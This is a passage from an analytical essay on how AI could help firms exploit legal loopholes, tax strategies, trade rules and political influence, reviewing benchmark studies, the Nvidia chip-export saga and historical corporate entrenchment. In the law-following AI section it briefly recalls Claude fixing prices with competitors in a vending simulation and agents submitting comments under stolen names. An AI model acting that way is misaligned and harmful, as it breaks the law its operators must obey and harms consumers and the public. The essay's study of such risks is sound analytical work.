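The main weakness of SocioHack is that language models did both the simulating and the judging. Liu and colleagues checked some of this work against human opinion. Gemini agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 decisions about whether a strategy matched a fix, and people accepted about 90 per cent of its answers about which actions a plan involved. These checks show that Gemini interpreted the plans much as people did, but not that the plans would have worked against a real regulator or in a real court.

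Some of the answers may also have been in Qwen's training data. Liu and colleagues took the historical loopholes from news reports, forums and policy documents, and Qwen's training data, which covers much of the internet, probably included descriptions of many of them. In their example about drug patents, the model's loopholes led to patches that resembled a 2003 law, then a 2013 Supreme Court decision, then reforms that Congress has not passed. People have debated those unpassed reforms in public for years, so the resemblance may not be evidence of foresight.

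The model still matched about half of the fixes in the imaginary worlds, where memory can't explain the results because nobody has written articles about those laws. But another language model had written those laws around common types of loophole, and human annotators had made sure that each loophole was discoverable. A real statute might contain no useful loophole, and a firm would first have to decide which of thousands of statutes to search.

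### Tax strategies

Tax is a harder test, because experts can judge whether a strategy works under actual law. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reconstructed 36 known American tax strategies from public sources, mostly the Internal Revenue Service (IRS)'s register of abusive transactions. Each took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct, and many lawyers with this expertise charge over $1,000 an hour.

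For each strategy, the researchers gave two 2024 models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a complete plan. A plan that didn't resemble the original strategy could still get full marks if it worked. A tax expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 plans by OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 by Claude 3.5.

One of o1-preview's successful plans appears to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions, IRS documents and other sources and found nothing like it. They can't rule out that the model had seen a private tax-planning document, but they think this unlikely because advisers guard such documents closely. This one case shows that a model can invent a tax strategy, but not how often it would do so if it weren't given the right laws to combine.

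The models were worse at recognising strategies that fail. The researchers altered each known strategy so that it could not work, then asked newer models whether it was at least "viable", which roughly means defensible enough to avoid penalties. OpenAI's o3 wrongly accepted 12 of the 36 altered strategies, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 20. The models' marks for complete plans also agreed poorly with the expert's.

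A firm would therefore have to pay people to check the ideas. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 ideas, 10 of which work, and o3 screens them. At the error rates in this test, about 340 would pass, including nearly all the good ones. If an expert charges $1,000 an hour and takes five hours to check each one, the checks would cost $1.7 million, or about $175,000 for each strategy that works. A multinational would pay that to save $20 million in tax, but a small company couldn't afford it. Until models get better at checking their own work, AI may mostly help large firms find new tax methods. Current models are considerably more capable than the ones in this test, so checking may already cost less.

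Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, built a tool for policymakers. They translated selected tax and company laws into formal rules, then had a program try many ways of arranging a multinational's subsidiaries and patents. The business was the same in every arrangement, so after-tax profits should have been roughly equal. Where some arrangements were far more profitable, the program identified the legal provisions they relied on. It found a famous scheme that multinationals had used for about 20 years. The researchers already knew about the scheme and had chosen laws relevant to it, so this does not show that the tool can find unknown schemes.

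### Legal zero-days

Sadler and Sherburn set five criteria for a legal zero-day. It must be a new discovery about how a law works, take effect without a lawsuit or an official decision, and come from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute doesn't count. It must also seriously disrupt government or society and take weeks or months to fix.

Sadler and Sherburn's main example is Australia's dual-citizenship crisis. The constitution has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901, but in 2017 several members turned out to hold a second citizenship, often inherited from a parent. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government risked losing its majority, and by their account the disruption lasted about 18 months.

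The case fits their criteria less well than they claim. The High Court had disqualified a candidate under the same clause in 1992, so the rule was already known. Some senators resigned at once in 2017, but the deputy prime minister stayed in office until the court ruled against him that October. The new information was mostly about the politicians' family histories, which an AI could have checked by comparing their parents' birthplaces with foreign citizenship laws.

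To test AI models, Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to plant a serious flaw in existing legislation. A lawyer might slightly narrow a definition, for example, so that conduct the law was meant to ban became legal. The models then had to find the flaw in the amended law. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models, scoring 10 per cent, but the confidence interval was 13.5 points either side, so its true rate could have been anywhere from zero to about 23 per cent. The other scores ranged from 1.85 to 6.67 per cent, and the intervals overlapped so much that the test could not reliably rank the models.

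This is a useful early baseline but weak evidence about current models. The gap between 10 per cent here and 61 per cent in SocioHack is probably due more to differences between the tests than to progress in AI. Each of Sadler and Sherburn's puzzles had only one correct answer, while a SocioHack environment could have ten, and the SocioHack model got many attempts with a score after each. A firm would also get many attempts, but feedback in real law is rarely as quick and clear.

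A firm would usually gain more from a quiet loophole that lasts ten years than from a legal zero-day, because everybody would notice the firm using a zero-day and the legislature would start work on a repair. A zero-day could still be valuable for a few months, for instance if it invalidated a regulator's powers just before a decision against the firm.

### Attempts, speed and secrecy

A government has to close every good loophole, because a firm needs only one, but the government can search first. Suppose that a draft tax law contains ten loopholes and a government's model finds six before the law passes. If a firm's model has an independent 60 per cent chance of finding each of the other four, it has about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it searches in exactly the same way as the government's model, it will find only the same six. The real chance would lie between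 these two cases, so a government should search with several different models and for longer than a firm is likely to.

A company with a single owner can adopt a new structure within weeks, while a new statute may take years. Governments can reduce this head start by announcing that a fix will apply from the day of the announcement, even if the legislature passes it much later.

Secrecy protects a loophole from governments and rivals. The IRS counters this secrecy by publishing a list of suspect transactions. *When the IRS Prefers Not to* describes the penalties that taxpayers and their advisers face if they don't promptly report a transaction on the list. Listing works best against schemes that many people use. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the accounting firm KPMG sold tax shelters to hundreds of wealthy clients, which gave the authorities hundreds of chances to notice. An AI could design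 a different scheme for each company, so an agency might never see the same one twice.

### Rules, standards and anti-avoidance law

Legislators can make loopholes less useful by using standards as well as rules. "Do not drive above 30 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. A driver can obey the rule and still endanger people in fog, but it is much harder to obey the wording of the standard while defeating its purpose.

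Courts can also interpret a rule according to its purpose. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a woman had created a company, used it to pass shares to herself at a lower tax rate, and dissolved it within days. She had followed the statute's wording on corporate reorganisations, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the company had no business purpose and the transaction was not the kind of reorganisation Congress had in mind.

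Many countries have since written a general anti-avoidance rule into their tax law. Britain's 2013 rule lets the tax authority cancel the tax advantage from an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. American law requires some transactions to change the taxpayer's economic position and to have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. SocioHack checked plans against specific written patches rather than general standards like these, so it may overstate how well such plans would work under tax law.

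AI complicates a test based on a transaction's purpose. It can write a plausible business reason for almost any transaction before anybody asks. But it may also leave a record of its search. If a tax authority obtained logs in which the AI compared 4,000 structures by tax saved and then wrote the business reason, the authority would have better evidence than it usually gets from a human adviser.

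Standards also have drawbacks, because they leave honest firms unsure in advance what is allowed and give officials more discretion, which lobbyists can try to influence. General anti-avoidance rules are also mostly confined to tax. Criminal law can't easily rely on standards, because people are entitled to know what it forbids before they act.

Licensing lets a regulator judge a firm's conduct as a whole, without having to write a new rule against each thing the firm has done. Pollman describes how London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017 because it considered Uber not "fit and proper" to hold one. Uber had used software elsewhere to avoid officials who were investigating it, and the authority also criticised its approach to public safety. Uber won the licence back in 2018, for a shorter period than normal, after agreeing to new management in London, independent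 oversight and a system for reporting alleged crimes. This protection works only in industries where firms need a licence, and only if the regulator is willing to withhold one from a company that voters like.

Finally, governments can use AI to find loopholes before a law takes effect. Liu and colleagues recommend this but stress that a model's suggestions are only hypotheses, which experts must check. Their patching results also suggest that drafters should not let a model write the repairs unsupervised. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 of their tax strategies to IRS researchers and published only five. A government can benefit from such work only if it still employs people who can tell real loopholes from false alarms. Even a widely known loophole can stay open, as the jukebox exception did for half a century, so the government also needs a legislature willing to close them.

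### Law-following AI

Another approach is to change how the AI behaves. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law for them. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because models can now read and reason about laws in ordinary language.

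The proposal would help prevent some of the conduct described earlier. A law-following agent would not fix prices with its competitors as Claude did in the vending simulation, or submit comments under stolen names. The proposal would also make it harder for an owner to run a criminal business without human accomplices.

Requiring AI agents to follow the law would do little about loopholes, because a firm that uses a loophole is obeying the law. A law-following agent would refuse to file a false tax return, but it could still move a patent abroad, change a company's legal form or send a regulator 500 detailed objections. Even a general anti-avoidance rule may not stop it. Such rules often cancel the tax advantage without making the transaction illegal, so an agent could carry out the scheme, disclose it and leave the authorities to challenge it.

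How much avoidance the agent refused would depend on how it read the law. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish a viable tax position from a correct one, which would survive in court. If the agent refused only positions with no reasonable basis, it would allow a great deal of avoidance. It would allow much less if it refused any position a court would probably reject, but it would then have to predict how courts will interpret a law's purpose.

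Developers could go further and train agents to respect the purpose of every law, but people often disagree about what that purpose is. A tax credit for research may exist to encourage research, to help a particular industry or to win a senator's vote. People are also entitled to arrange their affairs to pay less tax, within limits that courts and legislatures set. If agents refused to do anything that seemed contrary to a law's spirit, the companies that train them would in effect set those limits. A firm that wanted to avoid the restriction could train its own open model, as Liu and colleagues did.

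## Influence over trade rules

Trade policy can be worth more to a firm than a loophole, because governments often decide trade questions product by product or company by company, and a treaty can bind later governments. For example, a company that builds warehouse robots in Ohio with imported motors would want a tariff on foreign robots and an exemption from any tariff on the motors. If the robots contain export-controlled chips, the company also needs a licence to sell them abroad. It would want other countries to protect its patents and a treaty to stop them from demanding its source code.

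Firms have won far-reaching trade rules. The World Trade Organization's 1994 agreement on intellectual property obliges members to grant patents that last at least 20 years from the application date. Susan Sell's *Private Power, Public Law* (2003) traces the agreement largely to a campaign by twelve American companies. The companies also needed the support of American negotiators, who wanted the agreement too, and the consent of poorer countries, many of which accepted it to get better access to rich countries' markets. As with lobbying, the evidence on trade comes from firms run by people.

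### The Grossman–Helpman model

The best-known model of how industries obtain tariffs comes from Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*. Each organised industry offers the government campaign contributions that depend on which tariffs it chooses. The government then picks the tariffs that maximise total contributions plus *a* times the public's welfare. The resulting tariff on an industry's product is given by

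*t*/(1 + *t*) = [(*I* − *α*)/(*a* + *α*)] · (*z*/*e*)

- *t* is the tariff rate, so 0.05 means 5 per cent.
- *I* is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not.
- *α* is the share of the population with a stake in an industry that has a lobby.
- *a* is the value the government puts on a dollar of public welfare, compared with a dollar of contributions.
- *z* is domestic output divided by imports.
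- *e* is the elasticity of import demand, or the percentage by which imports fall when their price rises by 1 per cent.

Suppose an industry has a lobby, 10 per cent of people have a stake in some organised industry, domestic output is five times imports and the elasticity is 2, so *z*/*e* is 2.5. If *a* is 50, the right-hand side is 0.9/50.1 × 2.5, or 0.045, and the tariff is about 5 per cent. If *a* is 5, the right-hand side is 0.44 and the tariff is about 79 per cent.

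The tariff rises with *z* because a large domestic industry gains from the higher price on everything it sells. It falls with *e* because a tariff does more harm when it reduces trade more.

Economists have estimated very high values of *a*. Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi tested the model on American data in another paper called *Protection for Sale* (1999). They estimated the weight on welfare at about 98 per cent and on contributions at about 2 per cent, which makes *a* roughly 50. Kishore Gawande and Usree Bandyopadhyay, in *Is Protection for Sale?* (2000), estimated *a* at over 3,000. A government with that value would want more than $3,000 in contributions before it accepted a policy that cost the public $1, and the tariff in the example would be less than 0.1 per cent.

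These estimates suggest that contributions buy very little protection, but they may be unreliable. International agreements already limited American tariffs, so researchers often measured protection by the share of an industry's products that faced other barriers, such as quotas. *Protection for Sale with Imperfect Rent Capturing* (Facchini, Van Biesebroeck and Willmann, 2005) argues that this biases the results. Xenia Matschke found that the model fits American tariffs poorly unless it allows for the cost of raising revenue in other ways, which gives a government its own reason to favour tariffs. The model also predicts that imports will be subsidised in industries without a lobby, but in practice these industries usually get some protection.

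AI could change several terms in the formula. It could make an industry of thousands of small firms easier to organise, which would raise *I* from 0 to 1. But *α* rises as more industries organise, so each lobby gets less. If everybody had a stake in an organised industry, *I* − *α* would be zero and lobbying would produce no tariffs.

An AI-controlled firm with a single owner could have the opposite effect. If firms like it replaced widely owned ones and *α* fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the tariff at *a* = 5 would rise from 79 to 98 per cent, because the people behind the lobbies would bear hardly any of the cost to consumers. At *a* = 50, the tariff would still be about 5 per cent. *a* therefore matters much more than *α*, and it depends on how badly politicians need money and how readily voters punish them. AI could lower *a* by making campaign money more effective at winning votes, or raise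 it by helping voters see what a tariff costs them. The model assumes that the government knows each tariff's effect on welfare, so it does not cover a firm that gains by misleading officials.

### Who gets a tariff exemption

The evidence of political influence is better for tariff exemptions than for tariffs themselves. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on imports from China and let importers ask the US Trade Representative to exempt individual products. Officials were supposed to consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China.

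In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied 7,015 applications for tariff exemptions, of which officials approved 1,022 (14.6 per cent). They compared the outcomes with each firm's spending on campaign contributions and lobbying in the 2016 election cycle, relative to its assets. The tariffs did not exist then, so firms are unlikely to have spent the money to get an exemption.

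An increase of one standard deviation in contributions to Republicans, who held the White House, raised an application's chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points. A one-standard-deviation increase in lobbying spending raised it by 2.15 points, while the same increase in contributions to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. An approval added about $51 million to the median firm's market value, so a 3.94-point higher chance of approval was worth about $2 million per application.

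Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials were rewarding supporters and punishing opponents, because giving to Democrats should not have hurt a firm if contributions only bought the chance to explain its case. Firms that give to Republicans may differ from other firms in ways the study did not measure, but the result held when the researchers left out particular states and industries and accounted for the number of jobs at stake. Applications that met the official criteria also did better. The researchers estimate that without political connections, officials would have approved about 930 applications, only around a tenth fewer than they did. This is a net difference, since some firms lost exemptions because they had backed the wrong party.

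Contributions made no difference in a separate programme for steel and aluminium, which the Commerce Department ran under an inspector general's oversight. The steel programme also had a narrower test. Born, Brown and Hasija (2024) explain in *Who obtains political exemptions?* that a firm could ask for an exemption if no American producer could supply the amount and type of steel it needed. Outsiders can check that more easily than they can check harm to "American interests". The comparison can't show whether the oversight or the narrower test prevented political influence, but a government could adopt both. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Fotak and colleagues caution that their findings cover a single administration.

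A firm can also cut its tariffs by changing its product. Ford imported vans from Turkey with rear seats and paid the 2.5 per cent duty on passenger vehicles rather than the 25 per cent duty on cargo vans. It then removed the seats and sold many of the vans for cargo. An appeals court ruled against Ford in 2019, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $365 million to settle the government's claims. AI could check thousands of product designs against the tariff schedule to find similar savings, but customs officials could still look at how customers use the product.

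### Investor–state arbitration and treaty shopping

Many investment treaties let a company from one country claim compensation from another country's government before a panel of arbitrators instead of in that country's courts. The treaties typically promise foreign investors fair treatment, and compensation if the government takes their property. Treaty shopping means arranging a company's ownership so that it can use a treaty that would not otherwise cover it. This resembles the tax restructuring described earlier, but it gives the firm a right to sue.

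In April 2010 Australia announced that it would ban logos on cigarette packets. At the time, a Swiss company in the Philip Morris group owned the group's Australian business, and Switzerland had no investment treaty with Australia. In February 2011 the group moved the business to its Hong Kong company, which could use a 1993 treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The Hong Kong company began arbitration that November, on the day the Australian parliament passed the law. It argued that Australia had in effect taken its trademarks.

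The tribunal dismissed the claim in December 2015 without deciding whether the packaging law broke the treaty. It held that Philip Morris had abused its rights by restructuring mainly to bring this claim, when the dispute was already foreseeable. Philip Morris said it had other business reasons, but the tribunal did not find enough evidence of them.

The decision does not forbid treaty shopping. In a 2010 case that Mobil brought against Venezuela, another tribunal accepted that the oil company could restructure through the Netherlands to protect itself in future disputes, though not in existing ones. A new AI-controlled firm could set up a holding company in a country with favourable treaties on its first day, before any dispute was foreseeable. AI could compare the more than 2,000 investment treaties in force and find the one with the widest protection. Treaties often define an investor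 by where the company was formed, so they may cover a company even if an AI manages it.

Governments can limit this. Some treaties let a state refuse protection to a company with no real business in the country where it is registered, which would exclude many shell companies. Tribunals also normally award money and leave the law in force. But the threat of a large award can delay a law even if the claim later fails. New Zealand's government delayed its own plain-packaging law while it watched the Australian case, and parliament did not pass it until 2016.

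### Clauses on source code and data

Trade agreements can also limit how governments regulate software. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement, which took effect in 2020, bars its members from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of letting a company from another member sell its software. A Canadian law requiring developers of hiring software to hand over their code before selling it would probably break the agreement.

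The agreement makes an exception for a regulator or court that needs the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, provided it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. Canada could therefore demand a hiring tool's code after complaints that the tool rejected older applicants. It is less clear whether Canada could inspect every tool in advance, since a routine check of a whole industry may not count as a "specific" examination. It is also unclear whether the clause covers a model's weights, the numbers that largely determine how an AI model behaves, because they are not source code in the ordinary sense.

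Another clause forbids restrictions on moving data across borders for business. A government can still restrict transfers to achieve a legitimate public policy objective, but the restriction must not be disguised protectionism or go further than necessary. A regulator that wanted hospitals to keep patients' records in the country might have to explain why encryption and a right to inspect foreign servers would not be enough.

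Companies have good opportunities to shape the clauses in trade agreements. In the United States, for example, members of official industry advisory committees can read confidential negotiating texts. But a company usually can't enforce the clauses itself, so it has to persuade its own government to bring a case against a country that breaks them.

In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew US support for these clauses in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it wanted room to debate how to regulate large technology companies. The Trump administration has since sought similar promises from other countries, and its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia covers both data transfers and demands for source code. But since April 2025 a US Justice Department rule has limited the transfer of large amounts of Americans' sensitive data to China and several other countries.

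### Nvidia and chip exports to China

Nvidia's campaign to sell AI chips to China is the clearest current case of a technology company trying to change a trade rule. The company designs most of the chips used to train and run advanced AI. It once had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips, and China provided 13 per cent of its revenue, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The United States began restricting exports of these chips to China in 2022 because of the chips' possible military uses.

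Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that US export restrictions would push China to develop its own chips. Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu* reported that he called the controls a failure in May 2025, after a tighter rule had led Nvidia to warn of a $5.5 billion loss. Washington then relaxed the controls. The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* describes an August 2025 deal in which Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for export licences.

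In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, if the US government received 25 per cent. The next month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, began judging each licence application for these exports separately instead of presuming it would refuse. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Nvidia's most advanced chips remained off limits.

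BIS still approved far fewer chips than the companies wanted. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* revealed applications to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. BIS had approved over 879,000 of them, or about 26 per cent. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it sought, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they asked for.

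Nvidia also needed Beijing's consent. Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα* cites a September 2025 report that China's internet regulator had told companies not to buy a different chip, which Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. By mid-May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received one. A source told Reuters that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

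China wants its companies to use Chinese chips, and the American terms may have given it another reason for caution. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff while the chips pass through the United States. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says this routing reportedly made Beijing worry that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities.

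Nvidia eventually sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. In November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, while about 600,000 H200s waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. A full year of sales at the October quarter's rate would have brought in less than a fifth of the $50 billion that Huang had estimated China's AI market would be worth in 2026.

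Nvidia then lost political support in Washington. In late October the New York Times reported that US officials believed an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, was passing information to Beijing and was close to Huang. China's government denies the allegation, and Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. Huang resigned on November 12. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

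Between his resignation and his return, the administration closed a gap in the export controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries, and BIS had advised that its rules did not cover such rentals. A BIS rule issued on November 15 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit reported in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) converts to roughly 760 H200s.

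BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the agency to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to act. A company may therefore persuade one part of a government and still have another part decide against it.

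Congress may tighten the controls further. Two bills that would do so, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, have bipartisan support, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). At the Senate hearing on December 3, Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but denied that the company had knowingly broken export rules. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the Senate Banking Committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear on December 17.

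It is hard to tell how much Nvidia's influence achieved. The company got much of what it had asked for in 2025, and Huang had unusual access to the president. He told senators that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. But Trump also wanted a share of the revenue and an agreement with China's president, and Lutnick had pushed for looser controls too. Nobody has shown that the donation bought a licence. The controls might have loosened anyway, though perhaps later or on worse terms for Nvidia.

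### What an AI-run firm could add

An AI-run firm could pursue many more small trade advantages than its rivals do now. If it imported 3,000 components, it could request a tariff exemption for each one at almost no cost, with evidence arranged to fit the official criteria. It could also check every new trade agreement for changes that made a different supplier or factory cheaper. Competitors could soon do the same, and officials who received too many requests might demand evidence that is harder to produce, such as signed statements from other suppliers.

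Small countries may be easier to influence. A trade ministry with five negotiators might rely on an AI model to compare drafts of a long treaty, which creates the same conflict of interest as using a supplier's model to draft regulations. Even a failure to flag a broad clause on source code could benefit the model's supplier for years. The ministry could reduce the risk by asking another government to review the text.

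An AI-run firm might also test the definitions in trade law. The new chip rule, for example, covers companies that have their headquarters in China or whose ultimate parent does. A company with no office or staff would have no obvious headquarters. If two companies owned each other, as in Bayern's cross-ownership scheme, neither would have an ultimate parent in the usual sense. The rule would still let BIS require a licence by notifying a supplier that a sale carries an unacceptable risk.

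An AI-run firm would find it harder to copy Huang's relationship with Trump. It would also face governments with their own aims. American officials worry that American chips will strengthen China's military, while Chinese officials worry about depending on them. Better applications to export the chips would not have removed either worry. AI would probably help a firm more with decisions that no senior politician cares about, such as the import duty on a robot's motor.

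## When corporate influence becomes entrenched power

Nvidia probably influenced American export controls, but it did not have power over them, because the officials who loosened the controls remained free to tighten them. Influence means affecting what somebody else decides. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one party to a relationship can carry out its will despite resistance.

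Suppose one company processes 90 per cent of a country's card payments. It is dominant because its market share is far larger than any rival's. It has influence if the central bank plans to cap its fees but raises the cap after hearing the company's arguments, and it has power if the bank backs down because the company threatens to switch the payment system off. Its position is entrenched only if the company can keep it when the country seriously tries to take it away.

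A firm is entrenched when rivals cannot enter its market, the state cannot tax, divide or close it, and voters cannot change the rules it depends on. A water company usually has no rivals, because nobody will lay a second set of pipes, but it is not entrenched if the government can cap its prices or take it over.

The answers depend on what people can do in practice as well as on what the law allows. A parliament may have the legal right to close the payments company, but it won't if shops would then be unable to take cards for six months. If the country could build a replacement in three years for $2 billion, the company is hard to remove but not entrenched. Lasting a long time doesn't prove that a firm is entrenched, since it may last a century because its customers like it.

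### How past firms lost their positions

The East India Company came closest to being a state. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and by 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers. But it relied on Britain for its charter, its monopoly and the navy that protected its ships. When it ran short of money in 1772, it asked the government for a loan, and Parliament took the opportunity to start supervising it. In 1813 Parliament opened most of the trade with India to other British merchants. Much of the company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857, and the next year Parliament transferred the government of India to the Crown.

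The company was therefore still vulnerable to Parliament. But its Indian subjects had no vote there, and it ruled parts of India for more than 90 years before being replaced by the British government rather than an Indian one. A firm can be entrenched against the people it affects most even when a legislature on another continent can still curb its power.

Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of American oil around 1880 without an army or a legal monopoly. Secret discounts from the railways helped it, and it needed the state mainly to enforce its property rights and contracts. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil's Ohio company to leave the trust that held the group together. The group reorganised, and in 1899 it put its companies under a parent in New Jersey, which had changed its law to let one company own others. The restructuring got around the Ohio ruling, but the federal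 government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that split the group into 34 companies.

Rivals had already weakened Standard Oil by the time of the ruling that broke it up. New oil fields in Texas and elsewhere supplied competitors, and Standard's share of refining had fallen to roughly two-thirds. The break-up left its owners rich because they received shares in all the new companies, and John D. Rockefeller's fortune grew as those shares rose. Dividing a firm ends its control of a market, but the owners can still spend their money on politics.

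United Fruit, an American banana company, was the largest landowner in Guatemala and controlled the country's main railway and its main Caribbean port. In 1953 Guatemala's elected government began taking the company's unused land, offering as compensation the low value the company had declared for tax. In June 1954 the US Central Intelligence Agency organised a coup that removed the elected government, and the new government gave the land back.

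Historians disagree about whether the US government backed the coup in Guatemala to help United Fruit or out of fear of communism. Later events favour the second explanation. In July 1954 the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, and in 1958 the company agreed to create a competitor out of part of its business. It sold its remaining Guatemalan land in 1972. Even if the company's lobbying helped bring about the coup, it did not protect the company from an antitrust suit by another part of the same government.

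Foreign oil companies lost control of oil to the countries where they drilled. Mexico nationalised its oil in 1938. Iran did so in 1951, and Britain and the United States helped overthrow its prime minister two years later. The British company that had held the monopoly, now called BP, returned with only 40 per cent of a consortium, and lost that too after the 1979 revolution. Saudi Arabia bought out the American owners of its oil company in stages between 1973 and 1980. By then many producing countries had engineers of their own and were bargaining together, and the companies' home governments were less willing to use force.

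The economist Raymond Vernon called the underlying pattern the "obsolescing bargain". Before an oil company invests, the host country needs its money and skill, so the company can demand good terms. Once the company has drilled the wells, it can't take them away, so the government can demand more.

All these firms relied on a state that later turned against them or stopped protecting them. This pattern offers limited reassurance, because historians can give that explanation only for firms that fell. A firm can also hold its position for longer than most people live before losing it. De Beers dominated the world's diamond trade for about a century before producers in Russia, Australia and Canada began selling more of their stones independently.

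### Technology firms as geopolitical actors

In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argues that the internet could end a system that states have led for nearly 400 years, and he calls the new period the "technopolar moment". As one example, he cites technology companies acting against those involved in the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol without any order from the government. According to Singh and Reuel's summary of *Cloud Empires* (2022), Vili Lehdonvirta argues that the companies that were supposed to free people from repressive institutions now rule the internet like autocrats.

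The best evidence for this view is control of infrastructure. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, kept the country online with its Starlink satellites. Bremmer writes in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian naval forces, and that the Pentagon could not change his mind. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) go further in the six-essay collection *Oligarchic sovereignty*, writing that he cut off access to stop a planned counteroffensive. SpaceX has disputed reports of a shutdown.

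Unlike a lobbyist, who has to persuade an official to act, Musk did not need anyone's agreement. One Pentagon official recalled that the department couldn't even accuse him of breaking a contract. The Pentagon gained more of a say in 2023, when it signed a contract for Starlink's service in Ukraine.

Governments also depend on rented computing. Atal and colleagues report that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 63 per cent of the global cloud market and that Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud. The US Congress can tax Amazon or break it up. Indonesia can close Amazon's local business, but it would first have to move its immigration records, perhaps to another American company. European governments have tried to build their own cloud industry but have not yet succeeded, partly because European firms prefer the American services.

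In *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, written soon after Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Daniel Drezner argued that capital depends on the state at least as much as the reverse. He pointed out that China's government had brought its technology companies under control, that Washington had restricted chip exports despite the cost to American firms, and that Musk had needed Saudi money to buy Twitter and had accepted European rules on online content. What later happened to TikTok supports his argument, since its Chinese owner gave up majority control of the American business in January 2026 to satisfy a US law. His argument was weaker on Meta. He treated its falling share price as a sign of decline, but the company soon recovered.

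In his contribution to Atal and colleagues, Drezner also compares how long firms and states stay on top. He notes that none of the ten most valuable companies of 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one from 2000 was. Eight of the ten largest economies of 1980 stayed in the top ten. This is good evidence that firms find it hard to stay at the top, but a firm can entrench its power without being there. ExxonMobil, formed from two pieces of Standard Oil, has left the top ten but is still an enormous company. A firm could also control one country's payments for 50 years without ever appearing on such a list.

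By 2025 Bremmer's view had moved somewhat closer to Drezner's. He wrote that governments had regained a good deal of control and that companies could not expand AI or other advanced technologies without state support. He now worried less about firms replacing states than about a few technology leaders capturing a state. Musk spent nearly $300 million helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election, then led a government effort to cut federal spending while still running his companies.

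Atal and colleagues describe how this helped Starlink abroad. The US ambassador to the Gambia pressed a minister to license Starlink while the country faced cuts in American aid, and Lesotho promised a licence in the hope of goodwill. Like United Fruit, the company gained from its home government's power over weaker countries. But Cameroon, Namibia and South Africa had all restricted Starlink in 2024. Musk's influence was also great but depended on his relationship with Trump, and he left the government in May 2025 after they fell out.

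### International rules for multinationals

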